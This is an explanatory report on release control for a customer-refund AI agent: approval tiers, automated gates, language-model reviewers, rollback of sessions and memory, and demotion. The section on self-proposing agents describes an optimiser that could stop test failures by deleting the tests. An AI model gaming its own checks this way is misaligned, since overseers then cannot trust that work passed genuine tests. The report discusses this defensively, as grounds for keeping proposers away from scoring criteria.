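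A more direct check is to submit a change with a known fault and see whether the reviewer rejects it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends testing approval steps by making them fail on purpose. It also warns about reviews that record a rejection without blocking the action. Song would also test that the software stops before the action has any effect, and that it then behaves correctly after both an approval and a rejection.

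Letting software refuse a release is much easier to justify than letting it approve one. Software applies the same limit every time. Researchers at Princeton recommend minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before an agent goes into production. Whoever makes the final decision, software can refuse a candidate that misses these thresholds before anybody spends time on it.

### What companies say they allow

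VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed companies with at least 100 employees in 2026. In June, 66% of 157 respondents said their organisation already allowed some agents to deploy changes based on automated evaluation alone, or was working towards it within a year (VentureBeat, *The agent evaluation gap*, 2026). The share was 75% in July and 56% in August (Plumb, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, 2026). Only 5% of the June respondents said they fully trusted automated evaluation.

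The August figure combines 32% who already allowed such changes with 24% who were building towards allowing them. It also leaves out organisations that don't deploy autonomous agents. Across all 140 August respondents, the total was 47%. The June figure appears to include all respondents, so 47% is the better number to compare with it.

There was probably some movement towards caution. Among organisations that deploy agents, the share expecting to keep human review rose from 20% in July to 42% in August. The August sample contained more people with the final say over AI purchases, but support fell within that group too, from 88% to 61%. Each survey used a separate, self-selected group of readers and panel members rather than tracking the same organisations, so Plumb goes too far in concluding that there was a meaningful shift within the surveyed organisations.

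The bigger problem for the refund company is that respondents may have been thinking of changes made by agents rather than changes to agents. VentureBeat asked whether organisations would let an autonomous agent deploy "a code or system change", which describes a coding agent changing the company's software. Elsewhere the report refers to "agent changes", which could mean either kind. A company that lets a coding agent fix a web page once the tests pass might still require a person to approve a payment tool for its support agent.

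In an August survey reported by Plumb, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before deployment said that an agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year. This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone. But Plumb does not say how many of those releases a person had also approved, so we can't tell from this figure whether approvers would have caught the failures.

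### Tiers for the refund company

A company can set the level of approval by what a change could do and how easy it would be to reverse. Many teams already seem to assign work to agents this way. In the Splunk survey, finding the causes of faults and tuning alerts were common jobs for agents, while writing new code was at the bottom of the list. Help Net Security points out that a bad alert threshold takes a minute to roll back, while bad code in production is a bigger problem.

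These tiers would suit the refund agent while it only drafts replies:

| Change | What could go wrong | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A new greeting, which software adds after the agent has written its answer | An awkward email | Software, if the tests pass |
| A reworded instruction in the prompt | The agent decides some claims differently | A colleague approves the edit, and software handles the promotions |
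| A corrected order lookup with the same permissions | Wrong refund amounts in drafts | A colleague approves the fix, and software handles the promotions |
| A new model | Almost any behaviour could change | A person approves the start of the canary and the general release, and software widens the canary |
| A different refund rule, such as 45 days instead of 30 | The agent follows the rule correctly, but the shop doesn't want it | The person responsible for the shop's policy |
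| The power to pay refunds, or a higher payment limit | Money goes out that the company may not recover | The head of payments, at every stage |
| A change to the tests, the stop limits or these tiers | Later faults get through unnoticed | Two people who did not write the change |

The greeting is in the lowest tier because it cannot affect the agent's decision. A friendly sentence in the prompt could affect that decision, so it belongs one tier higher. Once the agent starts paying refunds in release 15, prompt edits and lookup fixes can also cause it to send out money, so they should move up to at least the same tier as a new model.

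Survey evidence supports treating a new model as a major release, even if it changes only one line in the manifest. In an October 2026 VentureBeat survey, 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a production system during the past year while keeping the application around it (Marshall, 2026, *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*). Of those, 70% said the change needed at least a few weeks of further engineering work, and 36% said it needed more than a month. Only 13% said it was close to changing a setting. These figures are respondents' own estimates.

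Software should assign the tier by comparing the new manifest with the old one, because authors can misjudge their own changes, as Anthropic did with the Claude Code caching change. If a release changes several parts, the highest tier applies. The software should also compare limits with the last values that a person approved. Otherwise somebody could raise the $50 payment cap to $100 in ten steps that each look minor.

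### How sure does the software need to be?

Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026), in *Structure Before Intelligence*, give a simple formula for when software should release something:

```
release if   p < W / (I + W)
```

Here *p* is the probability that the result is bad, *I* is the loss from releasing a bad result, and *W* is the loss from going without a good one. Holding the result back leads to a loss of *W*. Releasing a bad result leads to a loss of *I* + *W*, because the harm occurs and there is still no good version to use. The expected loss from releasing is therefore *p* × (*I* + *W*), and the software should release when this is less than *W*. In the study, *I* was 150 and *W* was 30, so the software released a result only if it estimated the chance of a fault at below one in six.

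For a new greeting, the refund company might put the cost of a bad release at $100 and the cost of going without a good one at $50. Software could release the greeting if the chance of a fault was below 33%. For stage 3 of the payment tool, a bad release could lose the daily limit of $18,000. Going without the tool takes about 30 hours of staff time a day, which costs $900 at $30 an hour. Software could release this stage only if the chance of a fault was below 900 / 18,900, or 4.8%. The formula leaves out harms that are hard to price, such as a shop's loss of trust.

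The calculation is easy, but the company needs a credible estimate of *p*. If it has released 300 greetings and none caused a problem, the rule of three puts the fault rate below about 1%. It has no such history for a payment tool. I think the strongest practical reason for a person to approve new powers is that nobody has the data an automatic decision would need.

The company can't use data from other kinds of action either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time within a defined class of actions, and doesn't count evidence from one class towards another. Under that rule, three hundred good greetings are not evidence that the agent handles payments well. The paper also recommends a permanent minimum of human approval.

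### How well an automatic gate works

Acharya and colleagues tested their release software on scientific calculations rather than on new versions of an agent. The problem is similar because a program can finish without an error message and still give the wrong answer. They used 60 test cases from two types of calculation, most with a deliberate fault. Each case asked for two results, for a total of 120, and a separate program scored these against the correct answers.

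All the methods ran the same required checks. They differed in when they ran optional ones and in what they did after a failure.

| Method | Correct results available at the end, of 120 | Wrong results released | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop everything at the first failure | 48 | 0 | 13.00 |
| Stop only the affected part | 64 | 0 | 15.50 |
| Fixed rules for extra checks and repairs | 83 | 37 | 11.07 |
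| Fixed rules, with extra checks on every result | 112 | 0 | 25.17 |
| Extra checks chosen by estimated risk | 100 | 0 | 19.65 |
| The same number of extra checks, chosen at random | 101 | 3 | 21.76 |

The study reports costs in its own units. The fixed rules had low costs because they never ran an extra check. They were supposed to run one when a measured error reached half the permitted size, but the errors in the required checks always stayed below that. The safeguard seemed sensible, but the system released 37 wrong results. The refund company should therefore test each automatic limit with a bad case to confirm that it triggers.

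Using the risk estimate to choose which results to check reduced extra checks by 31% and let no wrong results through, but it produced fewer correct results than checking everything. It is less clear that the estimate identified the right results to check, because choosing at random let through only three wrong results and the study was too small to distinguish three from none. Before any extra checks, the estimate ranked a wrong result as riskier than a correct one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

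An automatic gate can be so strict that it is almost useless. A more limited version of the estimate, which ignored the earlier steps behind each result, released nothing wrong, but in one of the two types of calculation it withheld 58 of 60 results, including all 20 that had no fault.

### A language model as the reviewer

The same study used a language model as the approver. The model could withhold a result that had passed the other checks, but could not release one that they had blocked. The researchers chose this arrangement partly because earlier work had found that language models used as judges favour longer answers and can change their verdict when the order of the answers changes.

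Using the model as a reviewer had no measurable benefit. With its first prompt, it returned "uncertain" whenever the optional checks had not run, so in a pilot with the fixed rules it released nothing. After the researchers revised the prompt to explain which checks were optional, it approved every result it received in the main test. Using the model to choose how to repair faults did not improve the outcome either.

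The study doesn't show that language models are unable to review releases, because the reviewer only saw results with no known problem and its prompt told it to approve those. Acharya and colleagues say the approval rate reflects this design, not the quality of the reviewer. The main test also used fairly small models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, which are well behind the best now available. The study does show how much a reviewer's behaviour can depend on a few lines of its prompt.

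The limit on the reviewer's power still seems sensible. At the refund company, a model could read each prompt edit and send doubtful ones to a person. If it misses a fault, the release still faces every other check. If it flags too many edits, people get extra work, so the company should count how many of its flags are right. GitHub's option to count Copilot's approval towards the required number goes further, because the model's approval can replace a person's. That may be acceptable for a change to a greeting, but not for a change to the payment tool.

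### Agents that propose changes to themselves

An agent could study its failed cases overnight and suggest a better prompt. Song lets an agent propose such a change but not release it. The proposal must include the failures that led to it, the exact edit, the parts of the behaviour contract it affects, test cases and a way to roll back.

In Song's product-review example, a program then proposed the repair. It received details of the cases where the agent had published personal data, and proposed a new line that put the rule on personal data ahead of the one on angry reviews. The program keeps a candidate only if it is at least as good as the version it would replace on every group of cases, better on at least one, and free of prohibited actions. The next candidate scored 95.5%, compared with 91.0% for the original, with no leaks in the test. These numbers are invented too, and Song's paper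 contains no controlled test of the method.

The refund agent also shows why Song forbids an optimiser to change its own scoring criteria. The agent might keep failing tests in which it should refuse a late claim. The optimiser could stop the failures by rewriting the prompt or, more easily, by deleting the tests. Acharya and colleagues have the same rule, so no model in their system can alter a target or a tolerance to make a result pass. Song also restricts access to some of the test cases so that nobody can adjust a prompt to fit them.

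The releaser should be ordinary code that checks fixed conditions, and a person should make any decision that needs judgement. Separating the proposer from the releaser is not enough if both are language models. If the same model does both jobs under two accounts, an argument that leads it to propose a change will probably also lead it to release that change.

An agent could also produce too many proposals. If it produced 50 bad candidates in a night and each had a 5% chance of passing the tests by luck, two or three would pass on average. Having an employee read all 50 prompts every morning would be tedious. The company could instead let the agent submit one candidate a day, chosen by its results on the development cases, and test it on cases the agent has never seen. The usual tiers would then apply, except that a person should always review a proposal that would give the agent more permissions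 or change what it may write to its own memory.

### What public rules require

*Statement 35* of Australia's technical standard for AI in government requires agencies to use a phased rollout, and suggests splitting traffic between the old and new versions or starting with a subset of users. Agencies must also apply change management, which typically includes an impact assessment, approvals, testing and a recorded reason for the update. They should understand what happens when a model updates automatically and whether they can turn automatic updates off. The standard doesn't specify who must approve a change or whether software may do so. It is written for government agencies, so a private refund company could use it only as a guide.

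The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to assess whether a system meets the Act's requirements before releasing it and again after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count as substantial. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

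In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the specific changes the maker intends to make, how it will test and introduce each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. For example, a company might use new images to retrain a program that reads X-rays, provided the new version meets accuracy limits set in the plan. According to the FDA's guidance, first finalised in December 2024, the plan should also state whether software or people will put each change into effect.

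Most business agents fall outside both the EU's high-risk rules and the FDA's. A refund agent, for example, isn't a medical device, and refunds aren't on the EU's list of high-risk uses. But a company that adapted its refund agent to screen job applicants in the EU could become the provider of a high-risk system, even if the model and most of the code stayed the same.

The FDA's approach is still useful to the refund company, because it shows how a person can approve a limited class of changes in advance. For greetings, such a standing approval could look like this:

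```
standing approval 31
signed by:        head of customer support
covers:           greeting templates in the draft-reply tool
must not change:  any other part of the manifest
conditions:       all regression tests pass,
                  two days in canary without reaching a stop limit
maximum:          five promotions a week
lapses:           31 December 2026, or after two rollbacks
```

A small promotion program with its own account checks these conditions. When a new greeting meets them, the program creates a single-use approval for that exact version and sends it to the release service, which checks it like any other approval. After two rollbacks, the standing approval lapses, and a person has to approve each new greeting until the head of customer support signs a new standing approval.

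## How is a release stopped or reversed when work is under way?

Suppose release 15 has reached stage 3 and is paying refunds at 19 shops when its wrong payments reach the stop limit. Payments stop automatically, but the agent is still in several hundred conversations and has promised money in some of them. An employee who then says "roll it back" could mean any of four things.

| Act | What the software changes | When it fits | Who can do it at once |
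|---|---|---|---|
| Stop widening | The release service refuses to add shops | The results look odd, but nobody has found any harm | Anyone on the release team, or monitoring software |
| Send new work to the old version | The router starts new conversations on release 14 | Release 15 gives worse answers | The employee on call, or monitoring software |
| Disable one tool | The gateway refuses every call to pay-refund | The fault concerns payments | The employee on call, monitoring software, or a shop for its own payments |
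| Halt running sessions | Software stops all model and tool calls in open conversations | Even a draft could do harm, for instance because the agent is leaking customer data | The employee on call, or monitoring software in a few listed cases |

None of these should wait for approval, because each one only reduces what the agent can do.

Halting sessions takes the most employee time of the four. If a third of stage 3's 900 daily requests wait for a customer's reply, and customers take two days on average, about 600 conversations are open at any time. Handing them all to employees would take 20 hours at two minutes each. Monitoring software should halt sessions only for the worst events, such as another customer's data appearing in a reply. On Tuesday, the better first response is to keep pay-refund off, send new conversations to release 14, and leave the open ones alone while somebody examines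 the wrong payments.

A halt may also take longer than expected. According to Anthropic's *Session operations*, interrupting an agent on Anthropic's hosted service stops the session but not a workflow run, a job that can stay open while the session is idle. To end the run, the developer has to send a message asking the agent to stop it, or wait. Developers can remove a tool partway through a session, but the service returns an error if a workflow run is open. The refund company should rely on its gateway, which can refuse a payment whatever the session is doing. Employees should archive the session rather than delete it, because deletion also erases the history the company needs to find out what happened.

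### A refund session caught halfway

On Monday a customer writes that a $38 lamp arrived broken. The agent, running release 15, asks for a photo and adds, "I'll refund you as soon as I have it." The company orders the rollback on Tuesday, and the photo arrives on Wednesday.

The session could finish on release 15, the version it started on. The agent's instructions and tools would then still match what it wrote on Monday, but the customer would be left with a version the company has just judged faulty. This is reasonable if the fault only affects payments, because release 15 can still read the photo and draft a reply with pay-refund switched off. An employee can then check the draft and pay the refund. The release database normally allows only one version per shop, so the company would need an exception for open sessions that expires after perhaps a week.

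Alternatively, the session could move to release 14. This stops the faulty version completely, but release 14 has never had a payment tool and now reads a conversation in which the promise of a refund appears to be its own. It may repeat the promise or tell the customer that the money is on its way. It is safer to start a new session and give release 14 a short summary of the order, the claim, the promise and any payment already made. Ordinary software builds this summary from the records.

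The third option is to end the session and pass the case to an employee, which is the right choice if the agent's notes or replies can't be trusted at all. The customer may have to repeat some details, and somebody still has to deal with Monday's promise.

For the lamp, the first option seems best as long as the fault only affects payments. Whichever option the company chooses, the employee should check the payment service's records before paying. Release 15 may have sent the money just before the rollback without receiving a confirmation, and a second payment would bring the customer's total to $76.

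### How an agent misreads its own history

van Dongen and Guardiani (2026), in *Updating AI Agents safely in production*, describe what can go wrong when a session changes version. In their hypothetical example, a fraud-detection agent calls a tool that scores payments from 0 to 10 and gets an 8, which is highly suspicious. Before the model reads the result, the company installs a new version of the tool that scores from 0 to 100. The model now sees the old 8 next to a description that says "0 to 100", takes the payment for nearly clean and lets it through. Nothing crashes, and the decision looks plausible in the log.

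The model interprets its history using the current prompt and tool descriptions, so a change to either can change what the history means. The model can mistake a person's approval under one policy for approval under another. If the history mentions a tool that no longer exists, the agent will probably ignore the call or make up a meaning for it. Rollback can cause the same error in reverse, since the old version would read a new score of 8 out of 100 as highly suspicious.

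Van Dongen and Guardiani write for Restate, which sells software that addresses this problem by keeping every installed version unchanged and pinning each running job to the version it started on. They give no figures on how often agents misread their history this way, but their explanation of how it happens is convincing. Pinning is a good default for an upgrade, but in a rollback it keeps the faulty version running. They accept that a team will sometimes have to move jobs off that version deliberately.

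Moving a job back to an older version can also make it stop. Temporal makes software for running long jobs, and its forum thread *Worker versioning and workflow routing* warns that an old version may be unable to replay steps a newer one recorded. The job then gets stuck, which is easier to notice than a misread score. The thread advises moving such jobs forward to a repaired version, or resetting them first.

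Temporal's *Recover pinned Workflows after a bad rollout* recommends moving a job to a compatible new version if its stored data are intact. If the data became corrupted recently, it recommends moving the job and also resetting it to its last step. If a simple replacement is acceptable, the team can end the job and start it again with the original inputs. Restarting a refund job this way would be dangerous, because it could pay the refund again unless the gateway first checks for an earlier payment.

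Jobs that wait for a person are the most likely to be unfinished when the version they started on is replaced. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, part of the guide to its toolkit for building agents, advises developers to store their own version number with a paused job and resume the job on the matching code, a mechanism they have to build themselves.

### What rollback has to restore

| Part | What happens if the rollback misses it |
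|---|---|
| The whole manifest | Release 14's prompt runs with release 15's order lookup, a combination nobody has tested |
| Routing | Software that asks for the newest version keeps getting release 15 |
| Permissions | Release 14 can call pay-refund, although its prompt says nothing about when to pay |
| Memory format | Release 14 can't read notes that a newer release saved in a different layout |
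| Stored memories | Release 14 reads a note saying "promised automatic refunds" and acts on it |

Changes to the memory format need preparation. The company can first release a version that reads both the old and new formats but writes only the old one. It switches to writing the new format once that version has proved stable, so there is always an earlier version that can read every note.

The notes are harder to deal with. Restoring Monday's copy of the whole store would remove what release 15 wrote, but also everything release 14 has written since for the other shops. In *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint from a small laboratory, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this problem on short text files that an agent had edited. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased later work by another writer. Comparing and merging the versions kept later work that was in a separate paragraph,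 but the merge did not go ahead when the edits overlapped. In another test, on a database, dropping a table that the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added afterwards, although the result looked exactly like the original.

The refund company should therefore label each note with the release that wrote it, so that it can remove release 15's notes one by one. Some products already keep the necessary records. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the service's log shows which agent and session a memory came from, and developers can return to an earlier version. i-SCOOP reports that the service has no dedicated restore command. It also reports that old versions are kept for 30 days, and recent ones for longer, so a team that finds a fault after six weeks may no longer have the version it needs.

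Labels don't catch every mistake. If release 14 summarises a bad note from release 15, the mistake survives in a new note labelled as release 14's. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, calls rollback the rarest capability in that information's lifecycle.

### What rollback can't restore

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or person responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A $38 refund to the wrong person fails the last two, because the recipient already has the money, and recovering it depends on them or a bank. An email containing another customer's address fails the third, even if the sender can delete the stored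 copy.

The two researchers also sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes. They put 333 in the lowest class and 115 in the highest, which covers messages to outsiders. These counts are rough. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI system's help, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a higher class.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which software can return to an earlier point, from the changes the agent has made in the world. If an employee restores the lamp session to a point before the payment, the agent has no record of the payment and may pay again.

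When an action can't be undone, the company can sometimes compensate for it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies to agents a method that database engineers have long used, called a saga. A saga splits a long job into small steps and pairs each with an operation that offsets its effects. For a wrong refund, the company might correct the shop's accounts, credit the shop for the loss and write to the customer. For a wrongly refused claim, it can pay and apologise, which repairs most of the harm if the customer hasn't already given up.

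People should write these operations in advance. The RAC paper warns that a language model asked to work out the compensation can choose the wrong operation or inputs. For example, the refund agent might charge the customer's card $38, which would be worse than the original mistake.

Some actions have no adequate compensation, so the company has to consider this before allowing them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying each action as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group. It also points out that compensation gets harder when several agents act at once. If an employee has already corrected the shop's accounts by hand, an automatic correction would make them wrong again.

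Spending caps limit the damage in the meantime, and delaying payments can prevent some of it. If the gateway holds every approved payment for four hours, the company can cancel any that are still waiting when it discovers a fault. After a full release to 16,500 requests a day, up to 2,750 payments would be waiting at a time. The delay only helps if someone checks results during those four hours. Most of the customers whose payments are cancelled will have been owed a refund, so an employee must then pay them. The company could keep the delay tolerable by holding only payments above $20.

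### A known-good version and a rehearsed procedure

AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* advises teams to name one version as the known-good baseline and roll back to it rather than to the previous version, which may be only an hour old. For example, if release 16 repairs release 15 but fails a day after going live, the team rolls back to release 14, which is still the baseline because release 15 was faulty too.

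AWS also recommends automating rollback, letting either a person or an alarm trigger it, and rehearsing it every quarter. Its target is to restore the old behaviour in under five minutes. AWS, which sells hosting for agents, gives no measurements of how quickly teams do this.

A five-minute rollback would be a good result for the refund company, since release 15 could pay out at most about $2,900 in that time, even at full volume. But those five minutes are counted only from when someone or something triggers the rollback. A fault that goes unnoticed for two days would affect 33,000 requests, and in the Claude Code cases most of the delay came before anyone ordered a reversal.

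The rehearsal should include work in progress, because an idle system is easy to roll back. At a test shop, the company could open a session that waits for a reply, put a payment in the queue and have release 15 write a memory note. An employee then orders the rollback, and a colleague checks what happened to all three.

### Versioning in existing products

Snowflake's agent platform has a simple form of rollback. According to Snowflake's *Cortex Agent versioning*, developers edit a live draft and commit it to create a numbered version that nobody can change. A label such as "production" points to one of these versions, and the customer's software calls the label. To roll back, a developer points the label at an older version.

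By default, requests that name no version go to the latest committed one, so committing a second or later version can also release it. The command that creates or replaces an agent leaves only version 1 and the draft, so a team that used it in a release script would lose its older versions every time.

*Managed Agents tutorial* (Nowicki, 2026) demonstrates a rollback on Anthropic's service. An agent sorts support tickets into four teams, and a new prompt rule sends anything that mentions API usage to the platform team. On the five billing tickets in the test, correct answers fall from four to two, then return to four when the calling software names version 1 again. Five tickets are enough to demonstrate the rollback, but too few to measure how well either prompt performs. Nowicki also notes that updates have no built-in approval step. Anyone with a key to the workspace can create a version,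 and callers that don't specify a version will get the new one in their next session. He recommends putting the pinned version number under review.

GitLab, which hosts code and development tools, pins agent versions by project or group. GitLab's *AI Catalog* explains that a project keeps its pinned version until someone with sufficient rights updates it, while the project that manages the agent always gets the newest version. The documentation gives steps for moving a pin to the latest version but none for moving it back. The agent's owners could presumably republish the old configuration under a new version number, but a customer would have to wait for them to do so.

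Every part of a product also has to use the pinned version. GitLab's *AI agent and flow versioning*, the company's record of building the feature, shows that developers checked chat, automatic triggers and several editing pages separately and had to fix some of them. Agents that GitLab provides have only one version, so customers can't pin them.

### When the old model no longer exists

An unchangeable version can still stop working, because it only names a model that someone else runs. *Model deprecations* reports that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic announced it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, and recommended Opus 5.5 as the replacement. Requests to a retired model fail. If release 14 used Opus 4.5 and the company running the agent made release 15 general on 10 January, it could roll back to release 14 for 12 days. After that, release 14 would still be in the database with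 a complete manifest, but it couldn't answer customers.

The date can also depend on where a company gets the model. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 on its own service on 15 June 2026, but Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* set 19 May as the date for agents on Snowflake's platform.

Notice periods for model shutdowns also vary. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. OpenAI normally gives six months for generally available models, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. On 11 June 2026, it announced that GPT-5 would shut down on 11 December. OpenAI also scheduled its stored prompts to end on 30 November, so a team that kept its old prompts only there would need its own copies.

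The refund company should plan for its fallback to expire. OpenAI publishes machine-readable shutdown dates, which the release service could check daily, raising an alarm 60 days ahead. The team would then combine release 14's prompt and tools with a newer model and test the result as a separate release. The team has to do this while the old model still works so that it can compare the two.

### Demotion

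A release can also lose its permissions even when nobody has found a fault. Suppose release 15 has been general for three months and then the payment service changes how it reports partial refunds. The canary results came from the old interface, so the company no longer has good evidence that the agent pays correctly.

In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of agents that run IT services, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue that promotion should be reversible for this reason. They recommend revoking it when the evidence, the interface or the conditions of use change materially. Warning signs include more unsupported actions and a change in what the monitoring data cover. After its promotion is revoked, the agent would return to shadow mode until replays and a canary have rebuilt the evidence. Nobody seems to have tested this proposal. Only two of the 22 systems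 they audited could change anything, and neither had results from a controlled comparison in production.

Demoting release 15 takes two moves in the release record, from general to canary and then from canary to shadow. When it returns to canary, it needs a new approval and its running score restarts at zero. The company can often demote only part of a release. For example, if one shop starts selling concert tickets, only ticket claims need to go back to employees.

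A full demotion would require about 70 full-time employees, since paying 16,500 requests a day by hand takes 550 hours at two minutes each. After three months of automatic payments, the company may have given those people other work, so it should decide before the general release how many of them to keep available and which requests they would handle first.
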